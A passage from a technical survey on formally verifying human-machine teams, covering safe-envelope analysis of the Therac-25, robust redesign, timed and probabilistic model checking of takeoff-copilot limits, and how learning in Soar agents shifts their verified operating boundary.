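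When deviations are sets of sequences, combining two harmless ones is always harmless, because a safety property fails only if some individual sequence violates it. When deviations are sets of extra transitions, however, combining two can produce sequences that neither produces alone. Designers then can't describe the boundary by listing tolerated mistakes one at a time. For example, a copilot might tolerate a pilot who repeats a command and a pilot who skips a step, yet fail with a pilot who does both. The manual would have to state which combinations of mistakes the copilot tolerates.

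### The Therac-25 and the Therac-20

Meira-Góes and colleagues used safe envelopes to compare the Therac-25 with its predecessor, the Therac-20, which had no record of such accidents. The Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that blocked the X-ray beam until the protective part, called the flattener in this model, had rotated into place. The manufacturer considered the interlocks expensive and left them out of the Therac-25.

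Ordinary model checking finds no difference between the two designs. Both are safe if the therapist chooses a mode, presses Enter, waits for the message "beam ready" and presses B. To compute the envelopes, the researchers added the constraint that the therapist fires the beam at most once. Each machine then has four largest safe sets. The biggest has 21 transitions for the Therac-25 and 26 for the Therac-20. The tool classifies the Therac-20 as strictly more robust, meaning that every safe set of the Therac-25 is contained in one of the Therac-20's, but not the reverse.

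Comparing the envelopes reveals the flaw. The Therac-20 remains safe when a therapist chooses the electron beam, possibly presses Enter, goes back with Up and changes to X-rays. None of the Therac-25's safe sets includes this sequence. On the Therac-25, if the therapist then confirms and fires before the flattener is in place, the patient receives an unprotected X-ray beam.

The researchers repaired the model without adding hardware by making the terminal ignore all keys from the moment it displays "beam ready" until the turntable has rotated into place. In the tool's analysis, the repaired Therac-25 is exactly as robust as the Therac-20, but this result covers only deviations by the therapist. A hardware interlock would also protect the patient if the terminal's program contained another error. The comparison leaves out this advantage because the terminal in the model always works as described.

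The two models of the machine also differ on which correction is dangerous. In the 2023 model, changing from the electron beam to X-rays (E, Up, X, Enter, B) can cause an overdose, because the turntable can lag behind the beam. In the 2020 model, the same correction can at worst give too little radiation, because the spreader moves at once and the beam setter can lag behind. This sequence is therefore inside one computed boundary and outside the other. Computing the whole boundary removes the need to guess which mistakes to check, but the result depends on the machine model just as much as any other proof does.

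The researchers in both studies also knew about the accidents before they began. The case shows that the method can be used to represent the flaw and find it in a small model, but not that engineers in the 1980s would have included the delay needed to detect it.

### How the algorithms find the envelope

The obvious way to compute an envelope is to try every set of extra transitions. In the small example, three states and two actions give 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible transitions. Two already exist, and the other 16 form 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets, each needing a separate check. The Therac-25 model, with five environment states and nine actions, has 225 possible transitions and more than 10⁶⁰ sets.

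Meira-Góes and colleagues turn this into a problem of controller synthesis, the automatic construction of a program that keeps a system out of forbidden states. Here, the constructed program controls the deviations, and it may block only transitions that the original environment lacks. The method works as follows in the small example:

1. Add every possible transition to the environment, and combine it with the controller and the property. A combined state records the environment's state and the number of *a*'s so far. There are seven such states apart from the error.
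2. Remove each state from which an *original* transition leads to the error, and repeat until nothing changes. State 1 after two *a*'s has to go, because the original step to state 2 would be the third *a*. Six states remain.
3. Go through the subsets of these six states. For each subset, block the extra transitions that would leave it. The transitions that remain form a safe set.
4. Discard every safe set that is contained in another.

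For example, one subset contains only the initial state and state 2 after one *a*. To keep the system inside it, the method has to block 1→1, 1→3 and every *a* from state 2. This leaves the three extra *a* transitions from state 3, which are the first row of the table above. The six states have 63 non-empty subsets, far fewer than 65,536.

The worst case is still exponential. The number of steps can grow as 2 to the power |Q_E| · |Q_C| · (|Q_P| − 1), where the three factors come from the numbers of states of the environment, the controller and the property. For the Therac-25 this exponent is 5 × 21 × 4 = 420, which is even larger than the 225 of the simple method. The method is faster in practice because few combined states are safe and because a shortcut skips subsets whose states are not connected. Without the shortcut, every case study ran into the five-minute time limit, and only the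 small example finished. With it, a laptop needed these times:

| System | Controller states | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | 21 | 4.9 |
| Therac-25, repaired | 19 | 0.9 |
| Therac-20 | 11 | 0.6 |
| Voting machine | 13 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Fare gates for London's Oyster card | 17 | 0.5 |
| Pump for pain relief | 105 | 1.9 |

The pump model was quick to analyse despite its size because the environment constraint limits users to actions that the interface allows. The constraint reduced the safe combined states to consider from 1,396 to 34. Like the assumptions that Ferrando and colleagues added, such constraints save time but exclude real behaviour if they are false.

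The pump tolerates a nurse changing the settings again before starting treatment, but not somebody unexpectedly unplugging it. The fare gates, which should prevent passengers from entering with one card and leaving with another, tolerate no deviations. This is useful for designers to know, because it means the guarantee depends entirely on people behaving as expected.

The tolerated sequences of the 2020 definition can be computed for larger models. Zhang reports a time of 1.2 seconds for a pump model that has 19,435 states when combined with its property. The worst case is also exponential, because the step that treats uncertain outcomes as errors may have to consider every set of states.

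### Redesign that enlarges the envelope

If a likely human error lies outside the envelope, the designers can change the machine. Zhang, Saluja and colleagues (2023) automate this step in *Robustification of Behavioral Designs against Environmental Deviations*. The designers supply the machine M, the deviated environment E′ and the property P that fails. The tool looks for a new machine M′ that satisfies P in that environment (M′ ‖ E′ ⊨ P).

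Some solutions are safe but useless, such as a therapy machine that never fires. Removing the Up key prevents the dangerous correction, but also every harmless one. The tool therefore tries to keep as many "preferred behaviours" as possible while also keeping the new machine cheap to build. Preferred behaviours are sequences that the designers list and rank by importance. To estimate the cost, the designers state how expensive it would be for the machine to observe each event, for instance with a sensor, or to block it.

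The method comes from supervisory control, a branch of control theory. It treats the old machine and the deviated environment together as the system to be controlled, and constructs a controller that blocks events only where the property requires it. Adding this controller to the old machine produces the new design. The tool tries different sets of events to observe and block, and finds the designs that can't be improved on one aim without getting worse on the other.

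It found two for the therapy machine. One blocks B until the beam setter reports that it has finished, much like the redesign researchers devised by hand in 2020. The other blocks Enter instead.

The tool found 16 such designs for a voting machine based on a real case of fraud in Kentucky. Some voters left the booth without confirming their vote, and a corrupt official then went in, pressed "back" and changed it. Removing the "back" button would stop the fraud, but honest voters could no longer correct a mistake. One of the 16 designs keeps the button but detects when the official enters or leaves the booth, and blocks confirmation if the official has changed the vote.

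Trying all combinations for one voter took 2,576 runs of the synthesis program and 25 seconds. Rules for skipping hopeless combinations reduced this to 195 runs and under four seconds without losing any of the best designs. A faster search, which may miss the cheapest design, took nine runs and half a second. Only the faster search finished within ten minutes for a pump with two medicine lines.

To apply this method to a copilot, designers would have to choose carefully which events the controller may block. The simplest way to make a team tolerate a pilot's mistake is to block the pilot's command, but the rule that the pilot has the final say forbids this. In supervisory control, events that the controller cannot block are called "uncontrollable". If the designers classify all the pilot's decisions as uncontrollable, the tool can change only what the agent does. It may then find no solution,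 which would mean that the property and the rule are incompatible for that mistake.

In such a case, the designers can also weaken the property, which Zhang proposes doing together with the redesign. The therapy machine needs to detect the end of both mode switches to prevent both overdoses and underdoses, but detecting one is enough if the designers accept an occasional underdose. A weaker property can have a wider boundary, but the manual must then state the weaker guarantee.

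### Behaviour that goes missing

All the deviations so far add behaviour to the environment. Meira-Góes and colleagues define them this way because removing transitions can't make a safe system unsafe. But removing transitions can keep a system from ever finishing its task, and many human failures remove behaviour, as when a pilot never answers.

*Non-Blocking Robustness Analysis in Discrete Event Systems* (2025) analyzes the removal of transitions. The designers mark a goal state, and a set of removals is tolerable if every other state still has at least one path to the goal. The boundary can then be described by the smallest sets of transitions whose removal leaves some state with no path to the goal.

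In the toy copilot from the first section, suppose the goal is for the pilot to answer. Two transitions lead from the state Warned to this goal, "agree" and "disagree". A pilot who never agrees is tolerable, because "disagree" is still an answer, but losing both transitions makes the goal unreachable. From Cruise, losing the warning alone makes it unreachable. Designers can use these small sets of lost transitions to see which actions have no substitute.

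Checking that a path to the goal exists gives a weaker guarantee than checking that the goal is always reached. A pilot who *may* answer a warning but stays silent forever passes the first check, yet violates the requirement "a warning leads to an answer". Adding a deadline turns this requirement into a safety property, so the earlier methods can handle a late answer as added behaviour. However, the model then needs an action such as "one second passes", which makes it larger.

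*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) adopts the 2023 definition, including the constraint that filters out physically impossible deviations.

Even with a complete envelope, designers still have to decide which deviations to protect against. Kang points out that no practical system can tolerate everything and that each safeguard adds cost and complexity. A self-driving car should cope with a failed sensor, but not necessarily with another driver who is trying to hit it. To find relevant deviations, Kang suggests borrowing guide words from safety engineering. Applying "more" to "the pilot answers within five seconds" gives a late answer, and applying "not" gives no answer. After deployment, a monitor can then distinguish deviations that the designers planned for from unexpected ones. Planned-for deviations trigger a prepared response,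 while unexpected ones call for something more drastic, such as an orderly shutdown.

### No copilot so far

None of the studies in this section applies these methods to a copilot or to any agent written in a cognitive architecture such as Soar or ACT-R. Their examples are medical devices, voting machines, fare gates and network protocols. The human operator in these cases works with a fairly simple interface, not an agent that pursues its own goals.

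The methods need a finite model made of separate actions, but the air-taxi copilot compares numerical sensor readings. Engineers would first have to replace the readings with a few categories, such as "reliable" and "unreliable", as the team model already does. Size is probably a lesser obstacle, at least for an agent like the takeoff copilot with its 15 rules, since the largest pump model had over 19,000 states. Zhang also excludes systems with machine-learned components and systems closely tied to physical processes, and considers only known events in an unexpected order, so an event that the designers never put in the model can't appear in the envelope.

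The air-taxi team model would be a good place to start because it already contains the necessary parts. The pilot's contract can serve as the expected environment, and the requirement with three excuses for using an unreliable sensor is a safety property. The earlier proof by hand already gives part of the answer. It relies on the contract's rule that the pilot answers every report, but not on the rule against answers at other times. A pilot who comments on a sensor without being asked therefore breaks the contract but stays inside the boundary for this requirement. Missing a single report, however, can take the team outside it.

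## Finding numerical limits of speed, time and probability

A safe envelope consists of separate actions, such as pressing a key. A pilot's manual must also give numerical limits, such as the highest speed at which the copilot's advice to stop is still useful, or the longest time the pilot may take to answer.

One such limit for the 2018 takeoff copilot is how far below V1 the agent must stop advising the pilot to abort the takeoff. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop. In an example with invented figures, V1 is 140 knots and the aircraft gains 4 knots per second. After an engine failure, the agent needs 0.3 seconds to make its callout, and the pilot needs another 2 seconds to begin stopping. The aircraft gains 4 × 2.3 = 9.2 knots in that time, so the pilot can begin stopping in time only if the engine fails at or below 140 − 9.2 = 130.8 knots. If the pilot needs 3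 seconds, the limit is 126.8 knots.

If the agent advises stopping for every failure up to 140 knots and the pilot takes two seconds to respond, the advice comes too late for failures between 130.8 and 140 knots. The aircraft takes 15 seconds to accelerate from 80 to 140 knots and spends the last 2.3 seconds in this range. US certification rules for large aircraft likewise distinguish V1 from a lower speed, VEF, at which the manufacturer assumes that the engine fails.

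The designers could lower the agent's threshold to 130.8 knots, but the crew would then have to continue the takeoff after a failure at 131 knots. An aircraft that loses an engine earlier needs more runway to get into the air, so there is also a lowest failure speed from which it can still take off. If that speed is above 130.8 knots, neither stopping nor continuing is safe at the speeds in between. Changing the agent's advice cannot solve this problem, and only a faster response, a longer runway or a lighter aircraft can help.

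### Repeated checks at different values

Subtraction is enough for this example. For an agent with many rules, engineers can set the failure speed to one value, run the model checker, and repeat with other values. Bisection keeps the number of runs small. It starts with a value at which the property holds and a higher value at which it fails, checks the midpoint, and continues with the half whose ends still give different results.

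| Check | Failure speed in knots | Pilot can stop in time | The limit is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | Yes | 110 and 140 |
| 2 | 125 | Yes | 125 and 140 |
| 3 | 132.5 | No | 125 and 132.5 |
| 4 | 128.75 | Yes | 128.75 and 132.5 |
| 5 | 130.625 | Yes | 130.625 and 132.5 |
| 6 | 131.5625 | No | 130.625 and 131.5625 |

After n checks, the original 60-knot interval has shrunk to 60/2ⁿ knots, so after ten checks it is less than 0.06 knots wide. The manual should give the lower end of the final interval, because the checker has confirmed that value.

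The result is a boundary only if the safety property switches between true and false just once along the scale. Suppose first that it does, and that a failure at one value implies a failure at every higher value. Let a be the highest value at which the checker found the property true, and b the lowest at which the checker found it false. The property must hold everywhere below a, since a failure there would imply a failure at a, and it must fail everywhere above b. The boundary therefore lies between a and b.

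If the property fails at some value x but holds at a higher value y, no single upper limit is correct, because a limit at or above x allows an unsafe value and a limit below x excludes a safe one. Bisection can easily return a limit that allows unsafe values. For example, if an agent fails for pilot delays between 3 and 5 seconds and again above 8, bisection from 0 to 12 checks 6, 9, 7.5 and 8.25 seconds, converges on 8, and never tests a delay between 3 and 5.

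Checking more values can't rule out a failure between two of them, so engineers need an argument from the structure of the model. One such argument applies when raising a value only adds behaviour, as raising the maximum number of errors does in a task model. Similarly, if the pilot may take *up to* c seconds, the model for six seconds includes every run of the model for four, so the result can change only once as c increases, from safe to unsafe.

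The argument fails if the pilot takes *exactly* c seconds. Suppose the agent repeats its warning after five seconds and discards any answer that arrives at that instant. Delays of exactly four or six seconds are then safe, but a delay of exactly five is not. If the pilot can instead take any time up to c seconds, the limit is just below five. This limit is more useful because a pilot who sometimes takes six seconds will sometimes take five. The takeoff example has a single change for a different reason. With the same acceleration and delays, an aircraft that is faster when the engine fails is also faster when the pilot acts.

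### Parametric timed automata

Bisection finds the limit of one parameter while the others are fixed. If the agent's delay and the pilot's reaction time also vary, and the engineers try ten values of each, they need 100 searches. Parameter synthesis avoids these repeated searches by leaving the unknown numbers as symbols and computing a constraint that describes the safe combinations. In a parametric timed automaton, for example, a guard can compare a clock with an unknown r instead of a fixed number such as 2.

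For the takeoff, let d be the agent's longest delay, r the pilot's longest reaction time, and m the time between the engine failure and the moment the aircraft reaches V1. The automaton has three locations, Failed, Advised and Stopping. The tool works out the constraint as follows:

1. Clock x starts at zero when the engine fails. The agent makes its callout at some moment when x ≤ d, and the automaton moves to Advised.
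2. Clock y starts at zero with the callout. The pilot begins to stop at some moment when y ≤ r, and the automaton moves to Stopping.
3. On arrival in Stopping, x can have any value from 0 to d + r.
4. The pilot is late if x > m. This can happen exactly when d + r > m, so the safe combinations are those with d + r ≤ m.

After a failure at v knots, the aircraft reaches V1 in (140 − v)/4 seconds. With this value for m and an agent delay of 0.3 seconds, the constraint becomes v + 4r ≤ 138.8, where r is the pilot's reaction time in seconds. Designers can use it to find the highest failure speed for a given reaction time, such as 130.8 knots for 2 seconds, or the longest reaction time for a given failure speed, such as 3.2 seconds at 126 knots. Each extra second of reaction time lowers the highest failure speed by 4 knots.

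No program can find these limits for every parametric timed automaton. Alur, Henzinger and Vardi proved in 1993 that it is undecidable whether any values of the unknowns let a model reach a given state, if the model may compare three clocks with unknowns. This means that no program can answer correctly for every such model in finite time. With only one such clock, the question is decidable. In an undecidable case, a tool may still finish, or it may run until the engineers stop it. Any failing combinations of values it has found by then are real failures of the model, but the other combinations are not yet proved safe.

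The question is also decidable if each unknown serves only as an upper limit or only as a lower limit. The takeoff model meets this condition because d and r are upper limits on how long a step may take, and m is a lower limit that appears only in the condition x > m. Raising d or r, or lowering m, can only add runs, the same property that made bisection valid.

### Continuous motion

The clocks in a timed automaton all advance at the same rate, but speed and position change at rates that depend on thrust, drag and braking. A hybrid automaton can represent these quantities because each of its locations has equations for how they change. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes a study in which researchers translated a Soar model of air traffic contingency procedures, carried out by a team of people and automation, into a hybrid automaton. They used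 it to verify safety properties as they gave the automation more autonomy.

Reachability analysis computes all the values that the quantities can have at each moment. It starts with the set of possible initial values and moves that set forward in small time steps. If the engine fails at 125 knots and the acceleration can be anywhere between 3.5 and 4.5 knots per second, the speed after 0.1 seconds is between 125.35 and 125.45 knots. After 3.3 seconds, the longest total delay for a three-second pilot, it is between 136.55 and 139.85 knots. This entire range is below V1 (140 knots), so the pilot acts in time even if the acceleration varies from moment to moment. For this pilot, the limit on the speed at which the engine fails is 140 − 4.5 × 3.3 = 125.15 knots, compared with 126.8 knots if the acceleration is a constant 4 knots per second.

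The sets in this example are exact. Drag, however, grows roughly with the square of the speed, and for such equations tools usually can't compute the exact set. They enclose it in a simple shape, such as a box, that is slightly too large. If the box contains no unsafe values, the system is safe. If it contains some, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach them. Engineers can then try smaller time steps or a tighter shape. The approximation can only make the proved limit more cautious than necessary.

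Simplifying the aircraft can have the same effect. An aircraft accelerates more slowly after losing one of its two engines. If it gained only 2 knots per second after the failure, the two-second pilot's limit would be 135.4 knots instead of 130.8.

Reachability in hybrid automata is decidable only in narrow cases. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues showed in 1995 that it is decidable if every quantity changes at a rate within a fixed range and is reset to a new value whenever that range changes. Without the reset, the problem is undecidable in general. Braking involves no such reset, because the aircraft begins to slow down from whatever speed it has. But a takeoff has only a few phases, and if the rates in each phase stay within fixed ranges, a checker can decide what is possible within any given number of phase changes. Undecidability therefore matters little for a takeoff, but it matters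 more for an agent that may switch modes any number of times during a long flight.

### Markov chains and decision processes

All these limits depend on a maximum reaction time, and designers can't name one that no pilot will ever exceed, so they can accept a small probability of failure. Probabilistic model checking computes this probability from the model instead of estimating it from simulated runs.

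In a Markov chain, every transition has a probability, and the probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to one. Suppose that in the toy copilot example from the first section, where the pilot may stay silent, the pilot answers a warning with probability 0.6 each second. If x is the probability that the pilot ever answers, then x = 0.6 + 0.4x, because the pilot either answers in the first second or is in the same situation again. This gives x = 1. The property "a warning leads to an answer" failed in ordinary model checking because the pilot might stay silent forever. That run is still possible in the Markov chain, but its probability is zero. For larger models, the checker solves a system of equations, one for each state.

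The probability that the pilot is still silent after n seconds is 0.4ⁿ. This is about 0.0016 after seven seconds and 0.00066 after eight, so "failure below one in a thousand" requires a deadline of at least eight seconds. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) gives two examples of such requirements for an agent on its way to a goal. One limits the probability of a collision to 0.01. The other requires the agent to reach the goal without a collision with probability at least 0.99.

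A Markov decision process also contains choices that have no probabilities, and a strategy is a rule for making those choices. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) defines the worst case as the least favourable probability over all strategies, which is the maximum when setting an upper limit on failure. Suppose the pilot may be attentive, with a 0.6 chance of answering in each second, or busy, with a 0.05 chance, and the designers don't know how often either is the case. The probability that the pilot doesn't answer for eight seconds then ranges from 0.4⁸ = 0.00066 to 0.95⁸ = 0.66. A range this wide means that the model contains too little information about the pilot to support a useful guarantee.

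The best case is the right one to calculate when whoever makes the choices wants to succeed. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial for the Storm model checker, uses the game Orchard, in which the players try to win before a raven reaches the orchard. With the best choices, they win with probability 0.6314, and Storm also returns a strategy that achieves this probability. Copilot designers could use the same calculation to choose the agent's actions, but they should assume the worst case for choices the agent doesn't control.

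A probability limit also needs a definition of which cases count. Suppose one takeoff in 100,000 has an engine failure (another invented figure), and the agent's advice comes too late every time. Late advice then occurs in only 0.001% of takeoffs, far below one in a thousand, even though the agent is useless. The requirement should count only takeoffs with an engine failure.

Designers can leave probabilities as unknowns too. If the pilot answers with probability p in each second, the eight-second deadline requires (1 − p)⁸ < 0.001, so p must be above about 0.578, which is an operating boundary for the human operator's behaviour. Van de Glind, Volk and Willemse have developed a method for models in which both probabilities and the rates of events may be unknown. According to TU Eindhoven's *Paper accepted at QEST+FORMATS 2026* (2026), the method uses Storm to find regions of values that satisfy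 or violate a requirement with a time limit.

### From Soar to PRISM

*Formal Analysis of Stochastic Cognitive Models*, by Ganeriwala, Chambers and colleagues, brought probabilistic model checking to Soar with a framework that translates Soar models into the language of the PRISM model checker. The *Schedule* for NASA's formal methods symposium (NFM 2026) lists their talk on 5 May. The work is part of MATRICS, the *Modeling and Analysis Toolkit for Realizable Intrinsic Cognitive Security*, which the US defence research agency DARPA funds. Collins Aerospace and the Florida Institute of Technology take part, as in the air-taxi project.

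MATRICS concerns users of mixed-reality equipment, which combines real and virtual surroundings. An attacker could flood a user with information to cause motion sickness, use real objects to clutter the display, or provoke confusing false alarms. DARPA wants proofs that a design limits these attacks, and such proofs need models of how users think and behave. Cognitive models would therefore represent the user, whereas in the copilot projects Soar controlled the agent and a short contract represented the pilot.

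Soar rules fit PRISM's language fairly well. A PRISM model consists of commands, each with a guard and one or more updates that have probabilities. The manual of PRISM gives this example, in which x stays at 0 with probability 0.8 and becomes 1 with probability 0.2:

`[] x=0 -> 0.8:(x'=0) + 0.2:(x'=1);`

The conditions of a Soar rule can become the guard, and its effects the updates. Translating numbers takes more care than in nuXmv, because PRISM's ordinary variables are true-or-false values or whole numbers, normally within a finite range. A translator could represent a throttle setting of 0.9 as 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. It would also need a range for the counter that overflowed in 2018, so the designers would have to decide how long the agent can wait.

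Competing operators can also distort the computed probabilities. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (2026) explains that when several commands are possible in a PRISM Markov chain, each is equally likely to be chosen. Suppose two Soar operators are possible and one of them makes a callout late. If the translator produces a Markov chain with one command per operator, PRISM reports a probability of 0.5 for a late callout, even though nothing in the agent makes the two operators equally likely. If the translator produces a Markov decision process, the choice is left unresolved and the maximum probability of a late callout is 1.

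Soar can also choose between operators at random according to numerical preferences. In one of its methods, the probability of choosing an operator is proportional to e^(q/t), where q is the operator's preference and t is a setting called the temperature. With preferences of 2 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. A faithful translation has to include these probabilities in the model.

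*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) had already translated another type of agent program into PRISM automatically. The translation takes tens of milliseconds and creates one variable for each of the agent's beliefs and one for the state of each plan. Each reasoning cycle updates the beliefs in one step and the plans in the next. Engineers can then use PRISM to calculate the maximum probability that the agent ever executes "go left" and "go right" at the same time. A result of zero means that the two plans practically never conflict in the model, whichever of its possible choices are taken. A higher result shows how likely the conflict can become, whereas an ordinary counterexample would show only that it is possible.

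Ganeriwala and colleagues also published *Compositional Reasoning over System Architectures with Integrated Cognitive Models* in 2026. The air-taxi proof treats the pilot as a black box and assumes that the pilot meets the contract. If engineers replace the black box with a cognitive model, they can check whether the modelled pilot would meet the contract. They still need evidence that real pilots behave like the model.

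Probabilities make it harder to combine contracts. If the pilot breaks a contract with probability at most 0.001 and the agent does so with probability at most 0.0005, the probability that at least one of them fails is at most 0.0015, even if the failures are related. Designers who want to argue that the pilot will catch the agent's errors can multiply the two numbers only if the failures are independent, which gives a probability of at most one in two million that both fail. Bad weather can make the failures dependent by disturbing the sensors and distracting the pilot at the same time. Calinescu, Gerasimou and Getir Yaman (2026), in *Verification of Multi-Model Stochastic Systems*, point out that many software-intensive systems require engineers to analyse several models jointly.

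### Where the probabilities come from

Trials with people are the most direct source of probabilities for human behaviour. If pilots respond in time in all of 1,000 simulator trials, the measured failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) deals with the same problem for software tools. It replaces the measured failure rate with an upper limit from a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, a standard statistical method. For 1,000 trials without a failure, the one-sided 95% limit is about 0.003. Bringing it below 0.001 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Few projects could run so many simulated engine failures, and pilots who experience one after another will begin to expect them, so they will probably react faster than in a real takeoff.

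Researchers can also derive the probabilities from a cognitive model. Sycara, Lebiere and colleagues (2015), in *Abstraction of Analytical Models from Cognitive Models of Human Control*, warn that a Markov model built directly from a small amount of human data may fit that data too closely and fail in new situations. They therefore built an ACT-R model of a person choosing between two ways to control a swarm of robots, derived Markov models from it, and compared both kinds of model with human performance. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, automatically turn a reinforcement-learning model of human behaviour into a decision process for a given scenario. A cognitive model can simulate as many decisions as engineers want, but those decisions are only as realistic as the model's theory of the person. A model that matches people's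 behaviour in routine tasks may not predict their behaviour in an emergency.

Errors in the probabilities change the limit. The toy copilot needs a deadline of eight seconds if the pilot answers with probability 0.6 in each second, but ten if the true probability is 0.5. Engineers can allow for such errors by giving the checker a range of probabilities. With a range from 0.55 to 0.65, the copilot needs a deadline of nine seconds in the worst case. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) covers decision processes that can use confidence intervals in place of exact probabilities. Narrower ranges need more data, and Schnitzer, Abate and Parker note in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2026) that learning such models can take a large number of interactions.

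Assuming that each second is independent of the one before can cause much larger errors. Lew, Mortenson and colleagues (2022) observe in *Development of a Dynamic Cognitive Modeling Architecture of Human Reliability Simulation* that performance varies both between people and within the same person. Suppose that during one warning in a hundred, the pilot is fighting a fire and answers with probability 0.05 in each second. The average probability of an answer in the first second hardly changes, falling from 0.6 to 0.5945. But the probability of no answer within eight seconds rises from 0.00066 to about 0.0073, and the deadline needed to keep the probability of no answer below one in a thousand rises from 8 to 45 seconds. A model based on averages leaves out the rare warnings when the pilot is busy, which produce almost all the late answers.

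The takeoff limit is sensitive to rare slow reactions in the same way. Suppose simulator trials suggest that pilots begin to stop within three seconds in 99.95% of engine failures. A limit of 126.8 knots then meets the requirement of keeping late stops below one in a thousand. If the true figure is 99.8%, that limit no longer meets the requirement. If pilots need four seconds to reach 99.95%, a limit of 122.8 knots does meet it, so an error of 0.15 percentage points in the estimate lowers the limit by 4 knots.

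Measured probabilities are of little use for predicting when the attacks that MATRICS considers will occur, because an attacker can wait until the user is busy. Engineers can instead model the attacker's timing as an open choice in a decision process, have the checker search for the worst moment, and use measured probabilities only for the user's response at that moment.

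## Agents that learn new rules or preferences

If an agent keeps learning after engineers have checked it, its operating boundary can move even if nobody edits the program. In the 2025 version of the air-taxi copilot, Ganeriwala and colleagues divide position errors into four ranges: normal, level 1, level 2 and safety. The agent never warns the pilot in the normal range and always warns in the safety range. In levels 1 and 2, it learns the pilot's preferences.

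Whether the agent warns about every GPS error of at least size e depends on what it has learned from the pilot. If the agent warns at both levels, this property holds for any e from the bottom of level 1 upwards. If the pilot rejects enough level 1 warnings, the agent stops giving them, and the property holds only from level 2, which starts at an error of 9 on the scale used in the trials. If the agent also stops warning at level 2, the property holds only in the safety range. A proof about the agent from before it learned to stop these warnings no longer applies afterwards.

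Soar's two kinds of learning affect the operating boundary differently. Reinforcement learning changes the preferences between actions that the designers' rules already propose. Chunking adds rules, so it can also introduce a choice the agent did not have before.

### New rules for a drone without a radio link

Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation*, studied chunking in an agent that takes over a drone when the radio link to its ground station fails. The agent started with these procedures:

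| Area below the drone | Timer | Action if the link stays down |
|---|---|---|
| Populated to lightly populated | 1 minute | Return to base when the timer expires |
| Lightly populated | 8 minutes | Return to base when the timer expires |
| Unpopulated | 1 minute | Descend to regain the link, then resume the mission |

The first two procedures overlap. The agent can start either timer over a lightly populated area, and it has no rule for choosing between them. In Soar, this is a tie impasse. The agent works out a preference in a subgoal, and chunking stores it as a new rule, called a chunk. The chunk's conditions come from what was in working memory just before the impasse.

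The researchers let the agent learn additional timers for lightly populated areas. The one safety limit was that the drone must not fly over a populated area without a link for more than a minute. They also guided the learning with strategies that pilots and air traffic controllers use on routine flights, such as preparing an alternative plan and watching for signs that the current one will stop working. They had found 19 such strategies in 29 reports about arrivals at Charlotte airport.

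Over a series of flight trials, the agent added timers of two and four minutes and learned to prefer shorter ones. Under the published chunk, the agent prefers a proposed operator with a two-minute timer to one with a four-minute timer. The chunk has no condition about the area below, so it applies wherever the agent proposes both. Neogi and colleagues explain that the agent could not predict exactly when it would reach a populated area. In their view, it had in effect learned to check its surroundings more often.

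Such a preference can move the boundary by several minutes. Suppose that only the timer makes the drone turn back, and count only the time before it turns. If the link fails e minutes before the drone reaches a populated area and the timer runs for T minutes, the drone flies over that area for T − e minutes. To stay within the one-minute limit, e must be at least T − 1. The link therefore has to fail at least seven minutes before the drone reaches the area with an eight-minute timer, three minutes before with a four-minute timer, and one minute before with a two-minute timer. Here learning made the agent safe in more conditions, but a chunk that preferred the longer timer would have made it safe in fewer.

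After the agent had learned, the researchers translated it into Uppaal, including its chunks, and checked it. *Assuring Intelligent Systems* (Carvalho, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2021) covers the same drone and proves that the translation is correct, which had not been proved for the 2018 translator. The 2021 method works for any learning mechanism that produces Soar rules, because a learned rule has the same form as one a programmer wrote.

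Five of the six requirements concerned the procedures. For example, a lost link must start a timer, and in a "turnaround emergency" the agent must reverse the drone's course. The sixth required learned rules to resolve ties between operators. Uppaal checked this requirement in two parts, which took about 1.2 and 21 seconds on average over 100 runs.

None of the six requirements directly states the one-minute limit. The emergency requirement comes closest, since its example is a drone over a populated area whose one-minute timer has run out. But it describes what the agent does once the emergency exists, and a drone with a two-minute timer might exceed the limit before its timer expires. The requirement about ties is met if the agent selects the "best learned solution", which, as worded, would also be true of an agent that had learned to prefer the four-minute timer. The proofs therefore show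 that the agent uses what it has learned, without showing that those learned choices are safe.

### A copilot that learns when to warn

The air-taxi team published its first learning copilot in 2023. It used reinforcement learning to learn how large a position error must be before the pilot wants a warning. A script played the pilot, and the agent's rewards depended on whether the script accepted or rejected its warnings. Neogi and colleagues report in their 2025 overview that the researchers ran 50 trials. After about 35, the preference for the rule that gives a warning settled near 1.70, and the preference for the rule that withholds it settled near −1.60. Other starting values can lead to a different final threshold. They call the decision to stop training "more an art than a science".

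The researchers tried several methods of choosing between the rules, including the temperature formula from the previous section and simulated annealing, in which the temperature starts high and gradually falls. The temperature still affects the agent's choices after training. If the competing rules have preferences of 1.70 and −1.60, an agent with a temperature of 1 withholds the warning 3.6% of the time, and one with a temperature of 2 withholds it 16% of the time. To get consistent behaviour, the designers have to make the trained agent always choose the rule with the higher preference.

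The 2025 copilot learns separately for each of its three sensors. Ganeriwala and colleagues list these preferences for the pilot:

| Sensor | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Warn | Do not warn |
| Lidar | Warn | Warn |
| Inertial unit | Do not warn | Do not warn |

The pilot was again a script. In each learning trial, the software introduced a random error and the agent decided whether to warn. The agent received a reward of +1 if its decision matched the pilot's preference and −1 if it did not. In the testing trials, the error grew step by step until it reached the safety threshold.

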